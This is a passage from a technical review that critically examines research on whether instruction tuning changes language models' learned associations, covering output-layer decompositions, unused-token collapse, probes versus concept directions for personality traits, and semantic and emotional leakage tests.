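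In Gemma-2-2B, tuning changed this average by less than 0.003 for every one of the 30 patterns, and the tokens stayed the same. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's tuning acted through parts of the network other than the output layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the patterns looked substantially reorganised. Several changed from brackets and punctuation in the base model to Turkish, Korean and English vocabulary in the tuned one. For one of these, the average cosine fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

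The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result, because this method can exaggerate changes but is unlikely to miss a large one. When two singular values are close, a tiny change in the matrix can mix their patterns. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has singular values of 1.00 and 0.99 and zeros off the diagonal, replacing the zeros with 0.01 rotates the patterns by about 32 degrees. With singular values of 1.00 and 0.50, the same change rotates them by only about one degree. In the tuned Qwen, the second to twentieth singular values run from 22.88 down to 14.31, so neighbouring values are often close.

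The sign of a pattern in the decomposition is also arbitrary, because reversing both its direction and its scores leaves the matrix unchanged. Miyashita's code lists only the highest scores. If the sign flipped between the two versions of Qwen, the list would switch to the tokens at the opposite end of the scale, even if the matrix had hardly changed. Qwen's output layer did change, but these results don't show how much. A more direct method would be to compare each token's row before and after tuning and report the size of the change relative to the whole matrix.

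Miyashita found one kind of content that persisted through tuning. Some of Qwen's patterns contained vocabulary he considered inappropriate to print, and these appeared in both versions with similar scores, so at least these groupings came from pretraining.

If the output layer of Gemma-2-9B is as stable as that of the 2B model, the tuned model's choices in the Holi experiment can't be due to new similarities between rows. The difference would have to come from earlier layers. The stability of the 9B model's output layer needs to be checked first, but the weights are public and the check takes little compute.

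### Rare and unused tokens

Lazić and colleagues studied Gemma 3, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens that Google reserved for later and did not use in training. They computed the average cosine among these tokens and among 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens.

| Gemma 3 model | Unused tokens, base | Unused tokens, tuned | Ordinary tokens, base | Ordinary tokens, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
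| 4B | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are similar because the training text never gave the model a reason to tell them apart. Weight decay shrinks every row a little at each step, and no text pulls an unused row towards any hidden state. Lazić and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, one step multiplies the distance between two unused rows by at most

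1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the greatest possible length of the hidden state and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on the training data. Once the model has learned that these tokens never occur, p is tiny and the rows move closer together at every step. The proof doesn't cover AdamW, the more complicated training method that developers often use, but the same collapse appeared when Lazić and colleagues trained small models with it.

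The collapse may slow further training. When Lazić and colleagues trained the tuned 1B model on logic puzzles, it needed fewer than 500 steps to reach about 90% accuracy if the symbols were adjectives or letters, and about 5,000 if they were unused tokens. They say the similar rows may be the cause, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because unused tokens are also unfamiliar in other ways.

The collapse happened in pretraining, and in all four model sizes the unused tokens are slightly less similar after tuning. In the 1B model, some rare tokens became more similar, often HTML tags and symbols from non-Latin scripts. For example, the cosine between one closing tag and a fragment of code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suggest that such tokens were missing or rare in the instruction data, but they can't verify this. The unused tokens don't fit this explanation well, since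 they were presumably missing from that data too and did not become more similar. In the 1B model their similarity had little room to rise, but this hardly applies to the 4B model, where the average fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

Lazić and colleagues also compared the singular values, after scaling each matrix to the same overall size. In all four model sizes, the tuned version had more of its weight on the two largest values than the base version, and the difference was greatest in the 1B model. This is possibly because tuning added the same vector to every row, which would enlarge one of the leading patterns. It could also raise the average cosine between ordinary tokens, which did rise in the 1B model. The softmax function would cancel such a vector completely on the output side. Repeating the comparison on centred rows would show whether anything else had changed. Tuning altered Gemma 3's rows,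 but there is no evidence that these changes affect which associations the model acts on.

### Correlated logits between related prompts

Logits don't depend on the coordinates of the hidden states, so an experimenter can avoid that problem by correlating logits instead of rows. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, did this with pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They put 10,000 different words in place of X, most of which suggest no particular city, and recorded the logits of 242 cities after the first prompt and 128 countries after the second. On half of the words they fitted a linear map

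country logits = W × city logits + b

and on the other half they compared the predicted logits with the real ones. For city and country the correlation was 0.89 in Llama 3. The matrix W often contains real geography. For 67% of countries, the city with the largest weight was in that country. But some weights reflect spelling, and "Indianapolis" raises "India" more than it raises "USA".

These correlations partly predict what a model learns unintentionally during fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one fact, such as the city where someone lives, and checked whether it also gave the matching answer to the related prompt.

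| First fact → second fact | Correlation of logits | Second fact followed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| City in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Fruit of the same colour → colour | 0.48 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| X + 1 → X + 2 | 0.93 | 0% | 9.1% |

The last row shows that a strong correlation is not enough, because it can spread errors as well as knowledge. In arithmetic, W mostly copies the same number across, so a model that learns "X + 1 = 2" also tends to answer "X + 2 = 2". Likewise, a model that learned that someone lives in Indianapolis then placed them in India.

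A high correlation can also be misleading. For word fragments, such as the first piece of a country's name, the correlation was 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 for whole words. But W contained no correct pairs for the fragments, and the second fact never followed. The correlation may have been high because raw logits include any amount shared by all tokens, which can vary between prompts without affecting the probabilities. Subtracting the average logit for each prompt would remove this shared amount.

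Peng and colleagues tested whether the correlations remain after tuning by fitting W and b on the base version of Llama-3-8B and applying them to the tuned version. They report that the map still worked for strongly correlated pairs, such as city and country. The pairs below involve comparisons, such as a fruit of the same colour and the colour itself.

| Pair | Base model | Base model's map applied to the tuned model |
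|---|---|---|
| Fruit and colour | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Food and taste | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gem and colour | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Name and country | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Animal and size | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Most of the correlation survives instruction tuning, though the drops for food and animals aren't trivial. Among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, it survives better in the larger ones. It shows the same resilience in Mistral 7B, an example of an untied model.

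The researchers attribute much of the effect to the vocabulary vectors. In one experiment, they replaced all the middle layers of a Llama model with a simple average and one new feed-forward network, which they trained on 1,024 paired texts about cities and countries. When they taught this small model new facts about cities, it gave the right country 97.7% of the time. When they scrambled the pairs, for example by matching Shanghai with Japan, the figure fell to 22.7%. This suggests that the pretrained vectors make true pairs much easier to learn than false ones. The full model may not rely on the same shortcut, since its middle layers could compute the link in another way.

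All this is good evidence that pretraining creates correlations of this kind and that tuning mostly preserves them. But the result may not carry over to the Holi example. There is little reason for instruction tuning to change what a model has learned about where Paris is, while developers may have deliberately trained the model on when to act on an association between a festival and a nationality.

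The measure also doesn't capture size. If tuning doubled every country logit, the correlation of 0.67 for names and countries would stay the same. In the example with 1,002 tokens, a move of 4 and a move of 2 would be equally correlated with the push along a's row, yet b is three times as likely after the move of 4 as after the move of 2. The results of Peng and colleagues are therefore compatible with these correlations affecting the tuned model's behaviour far more than the base model's, or no more.

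## Measuring correlations between concepts in the hidden states

The output layer can only show correlations between tokens. An association between concepts, such as a festival and a nationality, or loneliness and dissatisfaction, covers many words, and the output rows may not contain it. Researchers look for such associations in the hidden states, usually by measuring the angles between concept directions or by training probes to decode each concept and correlating the probes' predictions.

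Hsu and colleagues used both concept directions and probes on the same models. The concept directions suggest that base models lack the human pattern of correlations between psychological traits, but the probes suggest that base models have it about as strongly as tuned ones.

### The questionnaire task

The 272 students answered seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, with 114 questions in total. The questions form 16 subscales, each of which measures one trait, such as loneliness or extraversion. Hsu and colleagues put one student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt, told the model to respond as that student, and asked a question from another questionnaire. They repeated this with each questionnaire in the prompt. They counted the option with the highest logit as the model's answer, so larger logits alone could not change the result. They tested seven pairs of base and tuned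 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Both models in each pair got the same plain text.

The researchers then correlated the model's predictions with the students' real scores. For example, they gave the model each student's answers about life satisfaction, and checked how closely the loneliness it predicted followed the student's satisfaction. With 16 traits there are 120 pairs, and each pair has one correlation among the students and one from the model. A line through the 120 points relates the two:

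model's correlation = intercept + slope × students' correlation

If correlations of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 among the students become −0.6, 0 and 0.6 in the model, the slope is 1.5. If they become −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the slope is 0.5. The model has the right pattern in both cases, but its correlations are too strong in the first and too weak in the second.

A slope above 1 does not have to mean that the model has learned too strong a link. Suppose satisfaction and loneliness correlate at −0.5 among real people, with both measured in standard deviations. Given only a student's satisfaction, the best guess at their loneliness is −0.5 times that number. A model that always makes the best guess will produce loneliness scores that correlate with satisfaction at −1, because the guesses leave out everything else that makes people lonely. It would have to add random variation to get back to −0.5. (The real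 prompts contain many answers, often about several traits, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.)

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found similar exaggeration in commercial models. The researchers gave the models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a personality test and asked for predictions on nine other questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of 1.42, and the models that exaggerated most also predicted individual scores best (R² = 0.95). The researchers think that the models filter out the noise in people's answers. Adding random noise to one baseline model's predictions lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12. If they are right, a model with a slope of 1.00 may have learned the same links as a model with a slope of 1.35 and just give noisier answers.

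Hsu and colleagues doubt that noise explains all of the exaggeration. When they used one score per questionnaire and corrected the students' correlations for the questionnaires' unreliability, the slopes of the models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. The same correction on all 16 subscales gave slopes of 0.62 to 0.92, which show no exaggeration. Hsu and colleagues attribute these lower slopes to subscales with only two questions, whose reliability is hard to estimate. This dispute matters little for comparing a base model with its tuned version, since the human correlations are the same for both.

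Tuning raised the slope by 0.22 on average across the seven pairs (p = 0.011). In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen it rose from 1.28 to 1.53, a somewhat smaller increase than in Llama 8B. With its chat template, the tuned Qwen had a slope of 1.33 on a subset of 50 students, close to the base model's 1.28. But the samples differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the base and tuned models would remain with the template.

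Instruction tuning can't have created the correlations between these traits from nothing, because the answers of the base Llama 8B and Qwen 14B already contain them, at least as strongly as human answers do. Their pattern of correlations also matches the students' only somewhat less closely than two random halves of the student sample match each other.

### Angles between concept directions

To find the direction for a trait, Hsu and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing answers to all 114 questions, with that trait at its maximum or minimum, followed by an open question, such as how the person spends a weekend. The model wrote up to 128 tokens, and they averaged its hidden states over those tokens. They combined ten sets of random answers for the other traits with 20 open questions, which gave 200 "high" and 200 "low" replies. The direction is the difference between the average hidden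 states of the two groups.

The subtraction cancels any vector that all the states share, which avoids one of the problems with raw cosines between output rows, but stretching a coordinate can still change the cosines.

Sixteen directions give 120 cosines to compare with the 120 human correlations. An ordinary significance test would treat the pairs as independent, but each trait appears in 15 of them, so one badly measured direction disturbs 15 cosines at once. The *Mantel test* solves this by shuffling the names of the traits. In this example with invented numbers, swapping two names in the model's data ruins the match:

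| Pair | Students' correlation | Model's cosine | Model's cosine after swapping "loneliness" and "good mood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and satisfaction | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loneliness and good mood | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Satisfaction and good mood | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Correlation with the students' column | | 1.00 | −0.68 |

The test shuffles the names thousands of times (10,000 in this study). The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the students at least as well as the real names do. Three traits have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, but 16 traits have about 21 trillion possible orders. The *Mantel r* is the correlation with the real names, here 1.00. It measures only the pattern, so it stays at 1.00 even though all the model's cosines are weaker than the students' correlations.

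The Mantel r between the tuned Qwen 14B and the students was 0.66. It was 0.42 for the tuned 7B version and 0.03 for the tuned 3B version, and no base model exceeded 0.14.

Hsu and colleagues chose the layer for each model after seeing the scores, which inflates the results. When they used the layer nearest 60% depth instead, the largest Qwen's score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 and the 7-billion version's from 0.42 to 0.29, while the tuned Llama 8B's stayed at 0.37. The base models' layers were chosen the same way and still scored close to zero, so the difference between base and tuned models looks more reliable than the exact scores. Similar wording in the questionnaires doesn't explain the match, since controlling for it changed the Mantel r by less than 0.03 in every model.

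A more serious concern is that a base model could score low because its directions are noisy. Unreliable directions have cosines closer to zero, just as unreliable answers have lower correlations. Even in the tuned Llama 8B, only nine of the 16 directions had a reliability of at least 0.3 when the researchers compared estimates from two halves of the data.

The base models may also have written a different kind of text from the tuned models. After reading that someone is extremely lonely, a tuned model will probably describe a lonely weekend. A base model may well continue with more questionnaire items, and its hidden states over those tokens could contain little about loneliness, even if it can use the answers in the prompt when a question requires them. The directions in *From Simulation to Enaction* depended on the text in a similar way. Feeding both models the same prewritten replies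 would remove the difference in text.

The measured cosine also depends on how the directions are extracted. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-of-means directions for the same behaviour, computed from different sets of examples. Their cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. If two directions for one concept can be nearly orthogonal, a cosine near zero between two concepts is weak evidence that the model treats them as unrelated.

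Xu's directions for analogy depend in the same way on the choice of layer. The close match between the base and tuned Qwen 2.5 appears only if each direction can come from whichever layer gives the best result. With both directions taken from the layer that worked best in the tuned model, the cosine was between 0.17 and 0.46. In Llama 8B, it was at most 0.30 for any combination of layers. (Measures that compare whole layers avoid choosing a direction, but they can't isolate one association.)

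### Decoding traits just before the answer

The second procedure goes back to the questionnaire task. From the hidden state at the last token before the model's answer, the probe predicts how the real student answered that question. Hsu and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

sum over students of (answer − w · h − b)² + λ × (length of w)²

where h is the hidden state. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit the roughly 218 students in the training set perfectly and still predict nobody else's answers. The researchers trained on four fifths of the students, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every student had a prediction. They then averaged the predictions into trait scores and calculated their correlations.

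The predictions for individuals were weak, with an average correlation of 0.29 between predicted and real trait scores in the tuned Llama 8B. The predicted traits still followed the human pattern closely but exaggerated it, as we would expect from good guesses that leave out individual variation.

| | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, tuned | Qwen 14B, base | Qwen 14B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept directions: match with the human pattern (Mantel r) | −0.06 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
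| Probe: match with the human pattern (Mantel r) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Probe: slope | 1.63 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| Model's answers: slope | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.53 |

The last two rows suggest that tuning hardly changes the correlation inside the model but increases its effect on the answer. Several controls help us judge whether the probe slopes can support this interpretation.

Shuffling the hidden states gave a slope of only 0.25, which is reassuring, but scrambling the students' scores gave a less reassuring result. Probes trained on the tuned Llama to predict whole trait scores had a slope of 1.96. When the researchers scrambled the scores 100 times, the slope never reached 1.96, but it averaged 0.70. The hidden states therefore contain information about each student, but the procedure can produce a fairly large slope without it. One possible reason is that a ridge prediction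 is a weighted sum of other students' answers. If the probes for two traits use similar weights, their predictions will reflect the correlation between those traits in the training data.

The researchers also made artificial hidden states, starting from traits with the human correlations and adding random noise. A perfect procedure would return a slope of 1. With states of 4,096 numbers, theirs returned the following:

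| Signal relative to noise | Slope from the probe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.04 |

When the hidden states are noisy, a probe predicts several traits from whatever it can decode best, which makes the predictions more alike. Methods in psychology have the same problem. *The trade-off between factor score determinacy and the preservation of inter-factor correlations* (2023) reports that trait scores estimated by regression can correlate much more strongly than the underlying traits. According to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), personality traits predicted by machine learning tend to keep the general pattern of correlations but vary along fewer independent dimensions than self-reports.

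In the artificial data, a tenfold change in the signal moved the slope by 0.40. The slopes for the base and tuned models differ by only 0.07, so a change in noise could easily hide a real difference between the models.

Hsu and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the exaggeration they expected in each model. The expected slope was 1.48 for the tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen, above its observed slope of 1.38, and 1.11 for the tuned 14-billion version, 0.66 below its observed slope. They describe the corrected figures as approximate because they estimated the noise from the concept directions, which come from different prompts and tokens.

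They again chose the layers after seeing the results. In the six models where they tried several layers, the slope started between 1.35 and 1.60, peaked between 1.63 and 1.77, and was still above 1.5 at the last layer they tried. So the high slopes don't depend on a lucky choice of layer, but that choice could explain a difference of 0.07 between slopes.

Another difficulty is that the probe predicts fractions while the model must pick a whole number. Ridge predictions stay close to the average, so predictions of 2.6 and 3.4 for two students both become 3 after rounding. Averaged over nine models, rounding lowered the probe's slope from 1.60 to 0.71, below the 1.01 of the models' own answers. Hsu and colleagues call the drop from the probe's slope to the answers' slope *readout attenuation*, but on average there is no drop once the probe's predictions are rounded. In the tuned Qwen 14B, for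 example, the rounded probe had a slope of 0.97 and the answers 1.53. The study therefore doesn't show that the later layers weaken a correlation that the earlier ones contain.

### How both results can be right

The two procedures measure different things. A probe can detect a correlation that the model has not learned, because the probe learns from human answers. For example, a model's hidden state might contain the student's life satisfaction, copied from the prompt, and nothing about loneliness. A probe trained on real students would learn that satisfied people are less lonely and predict loneliness from satisfaction. Its predictions would show a strong correlation between the two traits, but that correlation would come from the probe's training data.

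This is a realistic worry, because hidden states preserve information from the prompt. Hsu and colleagues gave the tuned Qwen 14B artificial personality profiles and decoded the varied traits from its hidden states almost perfectly (r = 0.996). Shuffling the hidden states doesn't address this, because it destroys the copied answers along with everything else. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) recognises a similar imbalance in its comparison of a language model with ridge regression. The regression learns from other people's answers to the target question, which the language model never sees, so the paper treats the regression's score only as a reference.

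Two further experiments would help. One is to train the same ridge regression directly on the questionnaire answers in the prompt, without a language model. If that also gives a slope of about 1.7, we can learn little about either model from the probe slopes. The other is to train the probe to predict the model's answers instead of the students'. This would show which parts of the hidden state correlate with the model's own choices.

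Concept directions can't pick up the link in this way, because they aren't trained on the students' answers. But they reflect the link only if a lonely persona and a dissatisfied persona shift the model's hidden states in similar directions while it writes about weekends and friendships. A model without this arrangement could still use the link when a question calls for it, by retrieving the student's satisfaction from the prompt and combining it with the question about loneliness. The base Qwen 14B seems to do something like this, since its answers exaggerate the human correlations (slope 1.28) although the similarities between its concept directions hardly match them (Mantel r = 0.13).

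So the base models can act on the links, but only the tuned models' concept directions reflect them, at least in the text the models write. We can't tell from either procedure whether tuning strengthened the links or changed the readout. The nearly equal probe slopes suggest a changed readout, but they could also arise if both models only kept the student's answers available and the probe worked out the links from them.

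### Do the angles explain the answers?

If tuning affects behaviour by rearranging the concept directions, models with more human-like directions should give answers with steeper slopes. The two measures correlate at 0.90 across the seven tuned models (p = 0.006), compared with 0.17 across the base models. It looks as though correlations inside the models affect behaviour only after tuning.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.17 is weaker evidence than it appears. With seven models in each group, its p-value is 0.064. The base models also all have a Mantel r close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. Among the tuned models, size probably raises both measures. Controlling for tuning as well as size lowers the correlation across all 14 models from 0.69 to 0.55.

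The results from the smaller models are also evidence against a simple causal explanation. In the pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the Mantel r by only 0.02 on average, compared with 0.46 in the larger pairs, yet Hsu and colleagues report that the smaller models' answers still changed. Something other than the angles must have changed those answers, and it could have changed the larger models' answers too.

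The researchers say they have not shown *mediation*, meaning they have not shown that the measured directions carry the effect of the student's answers in the prompt to the model's prediction. One test would be to remove the satisfaction direction from the hidden states during the questionnaire task and see whether predicted loneliness still changes with satisfaction. If it stopped doing so in the tuned model but not in the base model, that would be good evidence that tuning made the direction affect the model's predictions.

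### A gap that tuning does not close

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a much larger gap between probes and answers, about the same in base and tuned models. They used CLadder, a set of short stories with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In some stories the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it without further training to 80 questions about stories that do not.

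| Qwen 2.5 model | Probe correct | Answers correct | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 99.4% | 51.2% | 61.3% |
| 7B, tuned | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 14B, base | 100% | 51.2% | 28.7% |
| 14B, tuned | 100% | 52.5% | 80.0% |

Tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters show similar results. Probes score about 97% or higher, while the models' answers score between 35% and 53%. Ding and Zhang list the lack of base models among their limitations, but in an appendix they report results for the two base models above and conclude that tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the gap is real, tuning does not generally connect the information a probe can decode to the model's answers. Any change tuning makes to the readout would then have to be limited to certain kinds of question.

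In this format, the answers seem to have almost nothing to do with the story. Ding and Zhang interpret the wrong answers as a return to common sense, but a model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, not half of them. The tuned Qwen 7B did little better on the stories that agree with common sense, where 53.7% of its answers were correct. Two of the tuned models answered "yes" to every question and scored 47.5% because "yes" was correct that often.

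The probe's success is doubtful too. The questions come in pairs, one asking whether the first thing causes the second and the other asking the reverse. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label the probe learns is partly confounded with the question's format, so the probe may partly detect which way round the question is. They therefore built six kinds of controlled item, such as stories in which two things merely share a cause. On these, Qwen 14B's probe and the model's own answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them on the items designed to show most clearly that the probe works. Probes also transferred poorly between wordings, averaging 67% accuracy on phrasings they had not been trained on.

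Changing the answer format had a large effect in both models. When Ding and Zhang asked which of two causal directions was correct, with the options labelled A and B, the base Qwen 7B scored 100% and the tuned version about 99%. According to their description of the scoring, A was always the correct option, so a habit of choosing A would produce the same result. The tuned model doesn't always favour A, since it chose A only 38% of the time in another two-option question. If the result holds with the options in both orders, base and tuned models can both use the information when the question is in a suitable format.

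Ding and Zhang also tested whether the tuned Qwen 7B uses the direction that distinguishes the paired questions. Removing it from a late layer reduced the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But setting the direction's strength to various other values changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the direction affects the output probabilities without controlling which answer is most probable.

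Copying the whole hidden state from a correctly answered commonsense story fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, while copying it from a random item fixed 13. But the state was copied after the last layer, where it already determines the output, so this may have done little more than transfer the other story's answer. Finding out whether tuning changes what the direction does would require removing it from the base model as well.

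## Measuring whether an association shows in the text

An association in a model's hidden states matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. Testing for this requires no access to the weights. The experimenter mentions one thing, asks about another, and checks whether the first influenced the answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Told that someone likes koalas, it gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. Idioms had this effect too. In one completed story, a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle. Gonen and colleagues call this *semantic leakage*, meaning that the prompt's words influence the answer more than their natural connection to it warrants.

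### The leak rate

A single school bus driver proves little, since the model might have picked that job anyway. Gonen and colleagues therefore run each prompt with the concept ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is") and without it ("His favorite food is"). A separate program scores how similar in meaning each answer is to the word "koalas". The prompt scores 1 if the answer written with the concept is more similar, 0 if the control answer is more similar, and ½ if they tie. The *leak rate* is the average score, given as a percentage. In this example the similarities are invented:

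| Concept | Answer with the concept | Control answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koalas | Eucalyptus leaves (0.62) | Pizza (0.11) | 1 |
| Yellow | School bus driver (0.35) | Teacher (0.18) | 1 |
| Green | Nurse (0.15) | Engineer (0.17) | 0 |
| Mice | Pizza (0.12) | Pizza (0.12) | ½ |

The scores add up to 2.5 out of 4, so the leak rate is 62.5%.

If mentioning koalas made no difference, both answers would come from the same distribution and each would be equally likely to be the one more similar to koalas, so chance is 50%. This assumes that the extra sentence has no other effect, which may not hold because most of the control prompts leave the sentence out. A stricter control would keep the sentence and change the concept, for example by comparing "He likes koalas" with "He likes trains" and scoring both answers against koalas.

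The leak rate also doesn't measure the size of the difference. A rise in similarity from 0.11 to 0.12 counts as much as a rise from 0.11 to 0.62. Unaffected answers count as leaks about half the time by chance, so the rate overstates the share of answers that leak. If half of the answers leak and the other half are unaffected, the rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

### Tuned models leak more

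Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts about colours, animals, food, jobs and similar topics, and tested 13 models, including five pairs of base and tuned Llama models. They sampled ten answers at each of four temperatures. (The *temperature* is a number that divides the logits before the softmax function. At 0, the program always picks the token with the highest logit.) They scored similarity in three ways:

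| Llama pair | BERTScore, base → tuned | SentenceBERT, base → tuned | OpenAI embeddings, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 → 72.6 | 64.9 → 71.7 | 72.8 → 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 → 71.5 | 65.1 → 65.2 | 73.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 → 75.4 | 63.2 → 66.8 | 75.9 → 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 → 78.1 | 65.9 → 68.8 | 75.5 → 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 → 76.3 | 68.1 → 71.2 | 75.2 → 77.3 |

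The tuned model leaks more in all 15 comparisons, though the BERTScore difference for the 13B pair is not statistically significant. But all five pairs come from one company and answered the same 109 prompts. Two human judges who didn't know the purpose of the test also compared answers, and their judgments gave a leak rate of 66.7% for the tuned Llama 3 70B. They rated only tuned models, so the evidence that tuned models leak more than base models comes entirely from the automatic scores.

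The base models also leak, at rates well above 50%, which counts against the idea that tuning creates these associations. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, found more direct evidence in the output probabilities of four base models. They gave each model a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word. Compared with a neutral sentence, mentioning a stereotyped place or activity roughly doubled the odds of the pronoun that fit the stereotype, even though the person in the sentence had no real connection to that place or activity. They did not use this measure on tuned models, which gave these pronouns a negligible probability at that position, probably because of the chat template. Running the tuned models on the same plain text might solve this.

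In another experiment, they tested whether the model is only making a reasonable guess about someone who likes koalas by changing the prompt to "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models they tested (four base–tuned pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still had leak rates above 50%, and four of the nine leaked more than they did when the prompt was about one person. So leakage doesn't depend on working out what Henry is like. The experiment is less useful for comparing base and tuned models, because only the tuned ones got the instruction "Complete the sentence:".

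### More leakage without a stronger association

Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuned models leak more because leaking answers are less generic and seem more informative, which tuning may reward. They leave this for future work, but a hypothetical example shows that this could be enough to explain the difference. A base model might give a man's favourite food as "the kind his mother makes", which is no closer to koalas when the prompt mentions them. Suppose that, in both models, specific answers have a leak rate of 80% and generic ones 50%. If 60% of the base model's answers and 90% of the tuned model's are specific, their overall leak rates are 68% and 77%. That difference is about the gap in the Llama 3 8B pair on BERTScore, although tuning has not changed any association in this example.

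Sharper output distributions can have the same effect. Suppose that a model can only answer "school bus driver" or "teacher". Then

leak rate = ½ + ½ × (P(bus driver) with yellow − P(bus driver) without yellow)

If mentioning yellow changes the bus driver's logit from 0.2 below the teacher's to 0.2 above it, the bus driver's probability rises from 45% to 55%, and the leak rate is 55%. With all the logits multiplied by ten, the probability rises from 12% to 88%, and the leak rate is 88%. At a temperature of 0, the leak rate is 100% in both cases.

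This fits Gonen and colleagues' finding that the Llama models leaked most at temperature 0 and generally less at higher temperatures. The rates in the table are averages over temperatures from 0 to 1.5, so part of the gap could come from tuned models having larger logits. Comparing the pairs at temperature 0 would remove this explanation, but it would not make the answers equally specific.

### Emotional leakage

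In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to emotional tone. They put a cheerful, neutral or unhappy sentence before an unrelated phrase, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier judged whether the model's answer was closer to the emotion of the added sentence than the control answer was. They call a shift towards that emotion *expression leakage*. They used a hand-written set of 60 phrases, each with three added sentences, and a larger set that a program assembled from web text.

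| Pair | Hand-written prompts, base → tuned | Web prompts, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% → 73% | 66% → 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% → 67% | 64% → 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 65% | 61% → 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% → 77% | 76% → 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70% → 73% | 73% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68% → 67% | 71% → 69% |

On the web prompts, tuning raises leakage in five of the six pairs, and the average across all six rises by 5.5 points. On the hand-written prompts, it raises leakage in only two pairs, and the average falls by 2 points. Köprü and colleagues also measured semantic leakage on the same answers and found the same split. Their significance tests compare each model's answers with its own controls, not with the answers of the other model in the pair. The hand-written set has only 120 emotional prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The web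 prompts are better evidence because there are more of them, but a general effect of tuning ought to appear in both sets.

Telling the tuned models to ignore irrelevant information did not reliably lower their leak rates. On the web prompts, the rates changed by anything from a 2-point drop to an 11-point rise. Even if these models can separate relevant from irrelevant context, this instruction isn't enough to make them do it.

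### Why the results on size conflict

Köprü and colleagues found that larger models mostly show less semantic leakage. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, found roughly the opposite. Both studies tested the tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Leakage rose with size from 61% to 70% to 80% on Smilga's prompts about colours, but fell from 91% to 87% to 79% on Köprü and colleagues' web prompts. Since the models are the same and both sets of figures come from SentenceBERT scores (though from different versions), the disagreement must come mostly from the prompts or the procedure.

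One likely cause is repetition. Smilga attributes most of the 3B model's high rate to the model repeating the concept. For example, after describing a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it described the candles as tangerine orange too. Köprü and colleagues set a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used.

A model can have a low leak rate because it gives the same answer whatever the earlier sentence says. Smilga's smallest model answered "a tree in the yard" whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. If the control answer is also the same, every such prompt scores ½ and pulls the leak rate towards 50%.

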